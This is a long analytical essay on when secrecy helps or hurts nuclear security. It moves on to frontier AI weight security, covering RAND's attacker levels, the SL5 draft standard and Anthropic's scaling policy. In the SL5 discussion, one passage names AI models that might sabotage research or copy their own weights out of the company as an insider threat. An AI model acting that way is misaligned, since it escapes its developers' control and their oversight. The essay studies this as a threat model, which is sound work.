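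The NRC reversed part of this decision in 2006, when it began releasing the cover letters of security inspection reports. The letters show whether inspectors found a problem and whether it was worse than green, but the reports themselves remain closed.

The original reason is convincing for a weakness that an operator has not yet fixed, but less so for the fact that inspectors found something, which the NRC has now published for about 20 years. A cover letter also gives residents a reason to ask their representatives what went wrong, and the representatives may be able to get a fuller answer.

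### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What a challenger gains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Closed hearing | A chance to question the secret evidence and the officials behind it | The public can't follow the argument or judge the result |
| Cleared lawyer or expert | Someone on the challenger's side who can read the documents | The lawyer can't discuss the secret parts with the client |
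| Judge reading in private | An independent check on whether the documents support the agency | Nobody there to explain what the documents leave out |
| Published summary or list of documents | Enough to know what exists and what to dispute | No way to check the facts |

A closed hearing with a cleared expert would have helped Mothers for Peace most. The group wanted to know whether the NRC had left out a particular kind of attack, and an expert who read the scenarios could have found out, whereas a judge might not have recognised an omission. The NRC refused because more people would learn the details, although it already accepts that risk when it shares SGI with operators' contractors.

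A resident represented by a cleared lawyer would have to trust someone who may be able to say only that the case is weak, not why. The resident may also know something about the site that would change the lawyer's view, but the lawyer can't ask about it without revealing the secret.

Letting judges read the secret papers in private adds the fewest new readers, and would have settled Thomas's doubt about whether the NRC's studies supported its conclusion. How much it achieves depends on who reads the papers and what they may decide. In Germany's existing procedure, the panel that reads them can't rule on the licence, and the judges who can may not be allowed to see them. The Bundesrat committee's proposal would have solved this problem.

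Published summaries are the only remedy in the table that reaches people who haven't gone to court. They are most useful when they include information outsiders can act on. The list of documents in the Diablo Canyon case let Mothers for Peace challenge the reasons for withholding each one. The group chose not to contest those reasons in its 2011 appeal, so the judges assumed that the NRC had withheld every document properly.

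## When does secrecy protect a site, and when does it stop others learning?

Secrecy makes it hard for residents and judges to check a site's defences. It can also stop operators from learning about one another's mistakes. An operator that finds a flaw in its alarm system may tell nobody, for fear that attackers will hear, while other sites keep using the same system. Whether secrecy makes the sites safer in such a case depends on how much the information would help attackers, how much it would help other defenders, and whether anyone can tell the defenders without the attackers finding out.

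### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't easily replace a cipher system that many soldiers know and the enemy may capture.

Much of computer security works this way. The American law professor Peter Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives firewalls, packaged software and encryption as examples. Users keep their passwords secret, but outsiders know a lot about the underlying design and can test it for flaws.

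Some nuclear secrets, such as lock combinations and patrol schedules, resemble keys because an operator can change them the day after a leak. An operator can't change the layout of a reactor building that quickly, so Kerckhoffs's principle implies that the defences should still work if attackers know the layout. The American design basis threat (DBT) already partly follows this principle, because it assumes that attackers know which equipment to look for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still restricts the drawings, which is a sensible extra precaution because attackers who have to work out the layout themselves need more time and may give themselves away.

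### When disclosure helps defenders

A defence that would survive disclosure may not benefit from it. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) set out four categories based on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Disclosure can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and defenders by showing them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it.

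| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The number of guards on duty at a particular site tonight fits the military category, because it is of little use to other sites. A flaw in an alarm system that many sites use fits the information-sharing category, because knowing about it would help both attackers and other operators. Most of the hard decisions in nuclear security concern this second kind of information.

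Swire also explained why computer experts and soldiers tend to disagree about secrecy. His earlier draft uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees that happen will walk around it, and may tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack. Hackers can easily attack a firewall thousands of times and learn from each failure, so its owner can't rely on hidden traps for long. Defenders can recover some of the advantage by moving the pits between attacks, or by using defences that intruders don't notice, such as hidden cameras.

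An armed attack on a reactor is more like the intruder's first visit, because it is rare and dangerous for the attackers, and they are unlikely to get a second try. This favours secrecy. But employees can watch a site's defences every day and learn things that outsiders can't. And if several sites use the same equipment, attackers can learn from an attack on one how to defeat the others.

Defenders also learn from repeated attacks. A firewall's owner quickly finds out what doesn't work, but a reactor operator may never face a real attack. The operator has to learn from exercises and from what happens elsewhere, so information about other sites' failures is especially valuable to it.

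Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected to the idea that computer security and physical security are fundamentally alike, because people notice if someone steals their chair but may not know that someone has hacked their computer. Nuclear operators have both problems, because they keep their physical security plans on computers. A thief could copy a plan without removing the original, and the operator might keep relying on a secret that attackers already had.

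According to Swire's model, publication does the most good when a system has many users, warnings can't be limited to the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to make users install a fix. Nuclear power differs in all three respects. A country has at most a few dozen operators, their security staff have passed background checks, and the regulator can order repairs. Private warnings should therefore work better for reactors than for software with millions of users.

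### An example in which secrecy helps

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two sites are equally valuable, and one guard team can protect only one of them at a time. An attacker will strike one site, once. The attack succeeds with probability 0.2 at the guarded site and 0.8 at the unguarded one.

If the attacker can see which site the team is at, it strikes the other one and succeeds with probability 0.8. If the operator tosses a coin to place the team and hides the result, the attacker has to guess, and its chance of success falls to (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5.

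The coin toss matters as much as the secrecy. If the operator always hid its team at the larger site, an attacker who guessed the habit would be back at 0.8. Knowing that the operator tosses a coin doesn't help the attacker, so the operator could publish its method and conceal only today's result, much as Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers.

Secrecy helps less if the attacker can scout. If the attacker has a probability *q* of discovering where the team is, its chance of success rises to 0.5 + 0.3*q*. That chance is 0.65 if *q* is 0.5, and 0.8 if an accomplice reads the guards' rota and tells the attacker where the team is.

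The result also depends on the team being unable to split up. If half a team at each site would hold the attacker's chance to 0.4 at both, the operator could do better by stationing the halves in full view than by hiding the whole team. Hiding the guards is most useful when there are too few of them to cover everything.

### What game theory adds

In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) used game theory to study whether a defender should tell the truth about how it has allocated its resources, lie about it, or say nothing. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

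Whether secrecy protects a site depends on what else the attacker knows. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, explain that the defender in an earlier model does best to tell the truth if it has no other private information and telling the truth costs no more than the alternatives. Seeing strong defences may lead an attacker to give up or choose a less valuable target, and hidden defences can't have that effect. In a related model, Bier also found that the defender prefers its allocation to be public.

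Secrecy or deception can be better if the attacker is unsure about the defender itself, such as how valuable its sites are or how well its defences work. Zhuang and colleagues extended the analysis to attackers and defenders who meet repeatedly. In some of their numerical examples, a defender gains by hiding its choices because attackers then take it for a less attractive target. But if the attacker can see each period's defences by the start of the next, the deception works only once. Similarly, a wall visible from the road could be kept secret only until it was built.

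Robert Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied another way defences give information away. Extra protection at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but attackers may also infer from it that the site is weak. Powell found that this disclosure generally outweighs the benefit of the protection if extra spending buys no more protection at weak sites than at strong ones. The defender should then allocate resources the same way however vulnerable each site is. If weak sites are easier to improve, strengthening them may be right even though attackers will notice.

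This supports the kind of uniform public minimum that the NRC now proposes to drop. A rule requiring at least ten armed responders at every reactor site doesn't reveal which sites worry the regulator, whereas a public order for one named site to hire more guards could reveal concern about that site.

Zhuang and colleagues considered only strategies without random choices, so their results don't cover the coin toss in the guard example. They also modelled a single defender, so their models omit the main drawback of hiding a weakness that several sites share, which is that the other sites can't learn from it.

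### An example in which secrecy hurts

Suppose that an operator finds and repairs a flaw in its alarm system, and that nine other sites have the same flaw. A site counts as exposed if it still has the flaw and attackers know about it. The result depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that attackers find the flaw without help.
- *u* is the share of sites that leave it unrepaired after a warning.
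- *l* is the chance that a warning sent only to operators leaks to attackers.

The last column uses illustrative values of *p* = 0.3, *u* = 0.2 and *l* = 0.1.

| Who learns about the flaw | Expected number of exposed sites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 9*p* | 2.7 |
| Everyone | 9*u* | 1.8 |
| Only the nine operators | 9*u*(*p* + (1 − *p*)*l*) | About 0.67 |

In the last row, attackers find the flaw themselves with probability 0.3. If they don't, they may learn of it from a leak, which adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. They therefore know about it with probability 0.37, and by then only a fifth of the nine sites still have it.

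The calculation assumes that a public warning always reaches attackers, that attackers who learn of the flaw know it affects all nine sites, and that no operator makes repairs without a warning. It also assumes that operators finish any repairs before an attack and that the repairs don't reveal the flaw. It counts exposed sites, not attacks or casualties.

With these numbers, silence is the worst choice and a private warning is by far the best, provided operators act on it as readily as they would on a public one. If they leave 80 percent of sites unrepaired after a private warning because there is no public pressure (*u* = 0.8), the expected number of exposed sites rises to about 2.66, which is worse than publication and hardly better than telling nobody. If public warnings still lead to repairs at 80 percent of sites, a private warning is better than publication only when operators who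 receive it leave fewer than about 54 percent of sites unrepaired.

Publication is better than silence whenever *u* is smaller than *p*. If attackers are very likely to discover a flaw, the operator gains little by hiding it. With *p* = 0.9 and the original values of *u* and *l*, silence leaves 8.1 sites exposed, publication leaves 1.8, and a private warning leaves 1.64.

Software provides some evidence about these effects. The study *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on those disclosed to a limited audience. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that spread faster and reached more targets. But the researchers wrote in an article for the LSE that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities also ended sooner. They took this as a sign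 that full disclosure made defenders act faster.

A nuclear operator couldn't count on the same result. A software company can send customers a fix overnight, but a nuclear site may need months to replace a barrier or an alarm system, and a single successful attack in the meantime could be disastrous. This makes a private warning more attractive during repairs, but it is a weaker reason for secrecy once they are complete.

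### Whether operators act on private warnings

The worked example depends heavily on *u*, and operators may have little reason to keep it low. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, point out that a company hit by terrorists would pay to repair its plant but probably not for all the harm to its neighbours. It is therefore likely to spend less on security than is best for society. Public knowledge of a weakness can create pressure to spend more.

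Shapiro and Siegel give an example from the electricity industry that is similar to the shared flaw. Many important substations use custom-made transformers that take months to replace, and power companies had not usually kept spares. Shapiro and Siegel say that the industry and the Department of Homeland Security began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles had highlighted the problem. The timing suggests that the articles caused the change, but doesn't prove it.

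They also argue that reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that examined the DBT in 2006, helped overcome the nuclear industry's resistance to stricter security. They attribute the NRC's removal of some weapons from the DBT to the industry's complaints about cost, but GAO found only an appearance of industry influence. Still, the case gives some reason to doubt that operators and regulators will always choose expensive protection when outsiders can't see the choice.

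A regulator can lower *u* without publicity by ordering repairs and inspecting them. Shapiro and Siegel think regulation has had limited success because companies don't always comply and regulators can become too close to them. They treat the history of the nuclear DBT as an example. But the NRC has strong tools, including power over licences and every site's security plan. It could also warn operators privately, set a deadline for repairs, and later publish how many sites had met it. This would put public pressure on operators without revealing the flaw to attackers.

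Another weakness of private warnings is that the sender has to know whom to tell. Shapiro and Siegel describe how two outside researchers, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, used performance data from a government website to find a flaw in the fingerprint system that the United States used to screen visitors. The researchers also worked out a remedy, which the government was adopting in some form by 2010. The system's managers had not considered the problem, so they would never have thought to send the data to experts who could find it.

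This argument is strongest for general information, such as how reliably a type of sensor works, because almost anyone might find something useful in it. Shapiro and Siegel accept that selective sharing is more likely to work when the government already knows that a specific site has a specific weakness, because it then also knows which operator to tell.

Even then, the information may not arrive. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 67 percent said the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000. One local official needed specific details for emergency planning and often couldn't get them, although the official doubted that withholding them would discourage a terrorist. The survey covered homeland security in general, so it doesn't show how often nuclear operators have this problem.

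### Learning from safety events and security events

Nuclear operators have a good system for learning from one another, but they built it for accidents. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how it works. After a safety incident, the plant investigates the root cause and draws lessons. Other operators receive the report through bodies such as the World Association of Nuclear Operators and, in the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). These bodies look for trends across incidents. INPO also inspects American plants to see how well they have applied the lessons.

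If a pump fails at one reactor because of a bad seal, the operator of a similar reactor can learn of the failure and check its own pump before the same thing happens. Bunn and Sagan found that "nothing remotely resembling this approach" existed for nuclear security. An operator whose guards failed to respond to an alarm had no comparable way to tell others why.

Five years later, Camp and Williams also wrote in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation* that security specialists had no counterpart to the safety industry's many forums. They cited Bunn and Sagan for this, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. Governments may also run private exchanges that outside researchers can't see. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative has more recently called for public reviews of significant security incidents, which suggests that the problem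 remained.

Publishing a safety report about a faulty pump doesn't affect how the pump behaves, but an attacker might read a security report and look for another site with the same weakness. This justifies keeping some security lessons from the public, but not from other operators. Safety learning doesn't depend on full publicity either, since INPO doesn't publish its evaluations of individual plants.

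Camp and Williams suggest that operators may also hesitate to disclose security incidents because they are embarrassed and fear losing public confidence. Swire argued that government agencies, too, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no competitors. An operator can easily describe an embarrassing fact as sensitive, and people without access to it can't tell whether it is.

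In an example from nuclear safety, the Japanese prefecture of Niigata planned a drill in 2010 for an earthquake combined with a nuclear accident. The scenario was plausible, since an earthquake had shut down the prefecture's nuclear plant three years earlier. The national safety agency advised that such a drill would cause unnecessary anxiety, and the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. Bunn and Sagan connect this with a "myth of absolute safety" that left operators poorly prepared for the 2011 Fukushima accident, which followed an earthquake.

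Incidents seem to be a strong motive for improving security when people hear about them. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in 18 countries with weapons-usable material. The experts named incidents far more often than any other factor as an important cause of recent changes in their countries' security policies. The survey recorded their opinions and didn't measure what caused each change. But if the experts are right, operators who hide incidents from one another also hide one of the best arguments for spending money on security.

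### What past insider failures can teach

An insider is someone with authorised access who misuses it or helps others do so. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Secrecy is a weak defence against insiders because they may already know the secrets. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

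Few details of nuclear insider cases are public, so Bunn and Sagan drew many of their lessons from elsewhere, including bank robberies, assassinations and espionage. Much of their advice is about dangerous assumptions, for example that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, that background checks will prevent them, or that colleagues will report obvious warning signs.

The 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, shows how secrecy within a government can cause a failure. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people there, an FBI-led task force in San Diego had found emails between him and a suspected terrorist. It wanted an investigation, but the Washington task force had jurisdiction and gave the case a lower priority. Each office thought the other was monitoring his later messages, but neither was. An official in Washington saw only Hasan's favourable performance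 reviews, decided the emails were research, and didn't pass them to Hasan's superiors. Bunn and Sagan also blame a slow removal process and officers' reluctance to cause trouble, so better sharing alone might not have prevented the attack.

The nuclear industry has also missed warnings. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and was arrested in Yemen in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. According to an NRC report, he had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and talked about a holy war. The rules required his co-workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. There is no evidence that he harmed any of the plants.

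Cases from other industries can also correct experts' assumptions. In a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible, and many nuclear sites planned for only one insider. Yet Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in other industries in which about 10 percent involved such conspiracies. In 1998, a group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons sites. An operator who knew only about incidents at its own plant might never have seen a reason to prepare for insiders working together.

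The evidence is largely anecdotal. Bunn and Sagan chose cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases show how security can fail, but not how often it fails or how many failures better information sharing would prevent. Banks and army hospitals also differ from reactors in ways that may matter.

Camp and Williams looked to espionage for lessons because it has a much larger public record than nuclear theft and sabotage, with more than 150 cases in the United States alone since 1947. Researchers have studied many of these cases in detail, including what motivated the spies and how the measures meant to stop them failed. Spy agencies have at least as much reason for secrecy as nuclear operators, so the need to protect sensitive details can't fully explain why so few nuclear cases are public. It may also matter that spies often go on trial and that nuclear thefts and sabotage are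 rarer.

### The intrusion at Y-12

In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. Y-12 is a Department of Energy nuclear weapons site, so the NRC doesn't regulate it. The protesters got through four layers of fencing and reached a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms on the way, but guards didn't respond until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the wall and pouring blood on it.

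Bunn and Sagan explain that a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Cameras that would have shown the cause of each alarm had been broken for months. Armed guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work, although it was not yet dawn.

The Energy Department's inspector general published a report on the intrusion that August. In December, three outside experts sent the energy secretary letters about security, and these letters later became public. Any operator could therefore learn that frequent false alarms and broken cameras can make an expensive detection system useless, without needing to know where the cameras were or how the protesters had chosen their route. Such a lesson belongs in the open source category of Swire's model once the site has fixed the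 fault, because it helps defenders everywhere and gives attackers little information about any other site.

The intrusion became public partly because the intruders wanted attention. Guards at another site might have ignored just as many alarms without any outsider hearing about it. Bunn and Sagan also don't show that other sites repaired their cameras or reduced their false alarms because of Y-12. The case shows that a government can publish useful security lessons, but it is only anecdotal evidence that others learn from them.

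In an earlier scandal at the same site, guards learned the secret plans for mock attacks in advance. In January 2004, the inspector general found that Wackenhut, the company that guarded Y-12, had been cheating in these exercises for years. Managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, how many attackers to expect and where a diversion would take place. They also replaced less prepared guards with better ones. Several participants said that defenders had disabled the sensors on their laser equipment so that no hit would register.

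Wackenhut's guards received "outstanding" scores for their exercises, and the company earned $2.2 million in bonuses. The details of how the company cheated were safe to publish afterwards and useful to anyone who runs such tests. If the inspector general had kept them secret, other sites could have continued to trust similar scores.

### Doel 4 and other unexplained damage

Sometimes investigators have little to share because they learned little themselves. In 2014, someone sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, forcing it to shut down. According to Camp and Williams, investigators could not identify the saboteur, which greatly limits what others can learn from the case. Without a suspect, no one can say what the motive was or whether colleagues missed warning signs.

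Other operators could still use some of the facts, such as how many people had access to the damaged equipment, whether anyone could work there alone, and what the plant changed afterwards. The plant's operator doesn't have to catch the saboteur to know these facts. It could share them privately with other operators and leave out anything that would help someone repeat the attack.

Doel 4 is a single case, and the public record of sabotage is too thin to show whether it was typical. But regulators can publish totals even when individual cases are unsolved or sensitive. An NRC study, cited by Bunn and Sagan, counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 American reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. These figures are enough to show operators that insider sabotage is a real problem without revealing how to carry it out.

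### The World Institute for Nuclear Security

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), based in Vienna, tries to fill some of the gap. It opened in 2008 so that people who run nuclear security could exchange practical experience. It holds workshops and produces good-practice guides, including guides on building a strong security culture (2009) and managing internal threats (2010). Bunn and Sagan presented early findings from their study of insiders at WINS workshops in Vienna and Johannesburg.

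A good-practice guide can recommend regular alarm tests without revealing that a particular site failed to do them. This makes it easier for people from different countries and companies to contribute. The IAEA's foreign review missions (IPPAS) share good practices in a similar way. But readers don't learn what goes wrong when a site ignores the advice. Bunn and Sagan wrote about "worst practices" because they thought people could sometimes learn more from mistakes than from successes.

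There is little evidence on how much these exchanges improve security. People attend workshops and read guides, but that doesn't show they change anything at their sites. INPO can inspect a plant to see whether it has applied a safety lesson, but in 2014 Bunn and Sagan knew of nothing similar for security.

One proposal is for states to investigate their own security incidents in depth and contribute as much as they can to an international collection of facts and lessons. The collection would include cases from outside the nuclear industry where they reveal a relevant problem. Operators would receive whatever "necessary secrecy will allow", which leaves each state to decide how much secrecy is necessary. A state could still withhold a report because it was embarrassing, so the collection would work better if someone other than the operator and its regulator reviewed what those two had left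 out.

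## What is public and what is secret in frontier AI security today?

Nuclear regulators publish the duty to defeat an attacker but keep the description of that attacker secret. Frontier AI is almost the reverse, because anyone can read estimates of how many experts and how much money an attacker might have, but the laws passed so far don't require developers to defeat any particular attacker. Where details are secret, it is mostly because a company chose not to publish them.

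### What developers protect, and from whom

A thief targeting a frontier model would want its weights, the trained numerical parameters that let whoever holds them run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), concentrates on weights because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research. Someone who stole them could run the model cheaply, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to protect than most of a developer's other secrets. They take up terabytes, so a transfer is easier to notice, and most employees can use a model without being able to copy it.

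Research methods are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that valuable methods may exist in code, slides, chat messages and researchers' memories, and that some can be explained in a few sentences. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen method could improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers and staff to use it.

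Developers also have to protect their training systems, including the data, software and specialised chips. An attacker may want to corrupt a model or stop work on it without stealing anything. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is therefore designed to keep a developer's most important assets accurate and available as well as confidential. Nuclear rules similarly distinguish between theft and sabotage.

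Possible attackers include hobbyists, criminal groups, dishonest employees and foreign intelligence services. Thiergart and colleagues add AI models themselves, which might sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company. Their draft treats this as a distinct kind of insider threat but doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for it.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024, RAND sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" categories (OC1 to OC5) and defined a Security Level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

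| Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support, for a year | $10 million | SL4 |
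| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with state support and expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The steps between levels are uneven. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. A developer at SL4 should be able to stop most standard operations by a leading cyber power, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year. It might still fail to stop an operation that such a state made a top priority.

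RAND published its method. Its researchers interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They then estimated which attackers could use each one. They generally placed each protective measure at the lowest level at which attackers could use the technique it was meant to stop.

Some of the evidence isn't public, however. The researchers included a few techniques because several experts said attackers had used them, although there was no public record of this. Many of the national security experts they consulted also said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders therefore have to trust some of the judgments behind the scale, as they do with the intelligence behind a design basis threat (DBT).

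The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale, so the scale is least reliable for the attackers that worry governments most. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

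RAND offered the levels as information for security teams, not as a standard they had to meet. It published the general measures for each level, but one of the SL4 measures is for a developer to designate details of its own weight security as sensitive. This resembles the nuclear split between public requirements and a confidential site plan, except that no government decides which details are public and which are secret.

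Other organisations have since adopted the scale, including Google DeepMind, which used RAND's levels for the security recommendations in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, kept the five attacker categories but wrote a separate set of levels for research methods. A developer could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights. A claim to meet SL4 is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies what it is protecting at that level.

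### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed public proposal for the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the task force's standard in March 2026. They thank contributors including security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though the contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

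The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues builds on SP 800-53, a public catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Many controls in the catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The draft reprints controls word for word, then fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI developers. For example, one NIST control calls for entrances with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses. The draft fills in that blank with every entrance and exit of a "Red Zone", an area where staff may process or store protected information.

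The IAEA's template for a DBT also has blanks, but a state fills those in privately. The SL5 draft puts many of its answers in the public text:

- Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times.
- Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved containers.
- The company must screen employees again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their access.

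None of this reveals how a particular company protects itself. The alarm times are like the American minimum of ten armed responders at a reactor, which does not reveal how a particular plant is defended.

The draft leaves other values open. Developers would keep the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves" and physically limit how fast data can leave, so an intruder who defeated the other defences still couldn't copy a whole model quickly. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte file would take about three months. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the threat. Each developer would have to choose its own, and an attacker who learned the figure could work out how long a theft would take.

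The draft also deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting, and leaves most ordinary controls for later versions.

### What a company cannot do alone

Thiergart and colleagues attribute their open questions to disagreement among experts or limited access to relevant information. Several of these questions concern measures governments use to protect their own secrets.

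Vetting employees is the clearest case. Under the draft, staff would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US security clearance form. The company would check it against sources that private employers may lawfully use, and would interview the people with the most access, as well as their references. Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting inherently limited and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with the government, or new legal powers. They are also unsure how to vet foreign employees to the same standard and how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow. American nuclear operators already have some of this help, since people normally need an FBI criminal records check before they can see Safeguards Information (SGI).

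For buildings, the draft adapts the government's published construction standards for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. But it lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager, rather than a government official, certify that a room complies. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. In the nuclear industry, the regulator has to approve an operator's site security plan.

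They also don't know whether commercial encryption equipment that meets a public federal standard is strong enough, or whether developers need the kind the NSA approves for classified information. Someone who knew what encryption the strongest states can break could answer more confidently, but a government would be reluctant to publish that information.

More government help wouldn't settle every question. For example, nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. The draft requires developers to isolate and screen outside data, but it acknowledges that the best available screening isn't good enough.

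### How the published attacker differs from a design basis threat

The main adversary in the SL5 draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The equivalent numbers for American nuclear operators are in a restricted document.

Publishing the number probably does less harm here than it would for a nuclear plant. A small armed group that knew how many attackers a reactor's guards had to be ready for could use that number to decide whether to recruit more people, but a foreign intelligence service learns little from a nonprofit's view that it might spend $1 billion. The $1 billion figure also describes an attacker that developers might one day be able to stop, so it doesn't reveal how strong any company's defences are now.

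The published numbers are also less useful to a defender than a DBT, because they indicate the scale of an operation but not which tools the attackers have or which techniques they currently prefer. The adversary characteristics documents give American nuclear operators that kind of detail about weapons and vehicles. RAND's list of techniques provides some of this information in general terms, but it can't include what only intelligence agencies know.

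A DBT also limits what the operator must do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its limit on what private guards can reasonably be expected to fight. The SL5 draft sets no limit, so a private company would have to withstand the world's strongest states, with no specified point at which a government would take over. Nuclear regulators might consider that unreasonable, but AI developers can't easily leave the problem to the armed forces, because a foreign state can attack a computer network without crossing a border.

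The IAEA also expects states to review a DBT regularly. The 2026 draft describes its adversary with the same numbers that RAND published in 2024. A count of human experts may become a poor measure of an attacker's strength as AI agents take over more of the work.

Above all, a DBT is binding, while AI developers can choose whether to follow the SL5 draft. A nuclear operator that can't defeat the threat described in its DBT may lose its licence.

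### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its security commitments since 2023 in a voluntary document called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

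The policy's online history (Anthropic, 2026) lists 17 kinds of security control that Anthropic was planning in October 2024. One is planting fake model weights to catch intruders. Announcing this in general terms does little harm to security, because an intruder who knows that some files are fake still doesn't know which ones. The company described its controls only at a high level, explaining that it was balancing transparency against the need to protect sensitive details.

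Those controls were for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). For the security part, Anthropic would assess whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It covered state-backed hackers only if they used broad, untargeted methods.

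In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to help make weapons, and that a trick that disabled the model's safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. Theft may be the less likely route, but a thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

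Anyone could read about this exclusion and object to it. A nuclear regulator that excluded a certain kind of insider would normally record the decision in a document the public can't see.

### The 2026 revision

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The policy includes a table that sets the two side by side. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8.

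| If AI systems could | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Complete ambitious security research projects and monitor all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

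SL4 therefore appears only as a recommendation. Anthropic's plan for the risk of new chemical and biological weapons starts from ASL-3, which wasn't designed to stop a targeted attack by a state. Anthropic argues that it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, because less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped development to meet them. This concern about competition is serious, but the weights remain just as vulnerable to theft.

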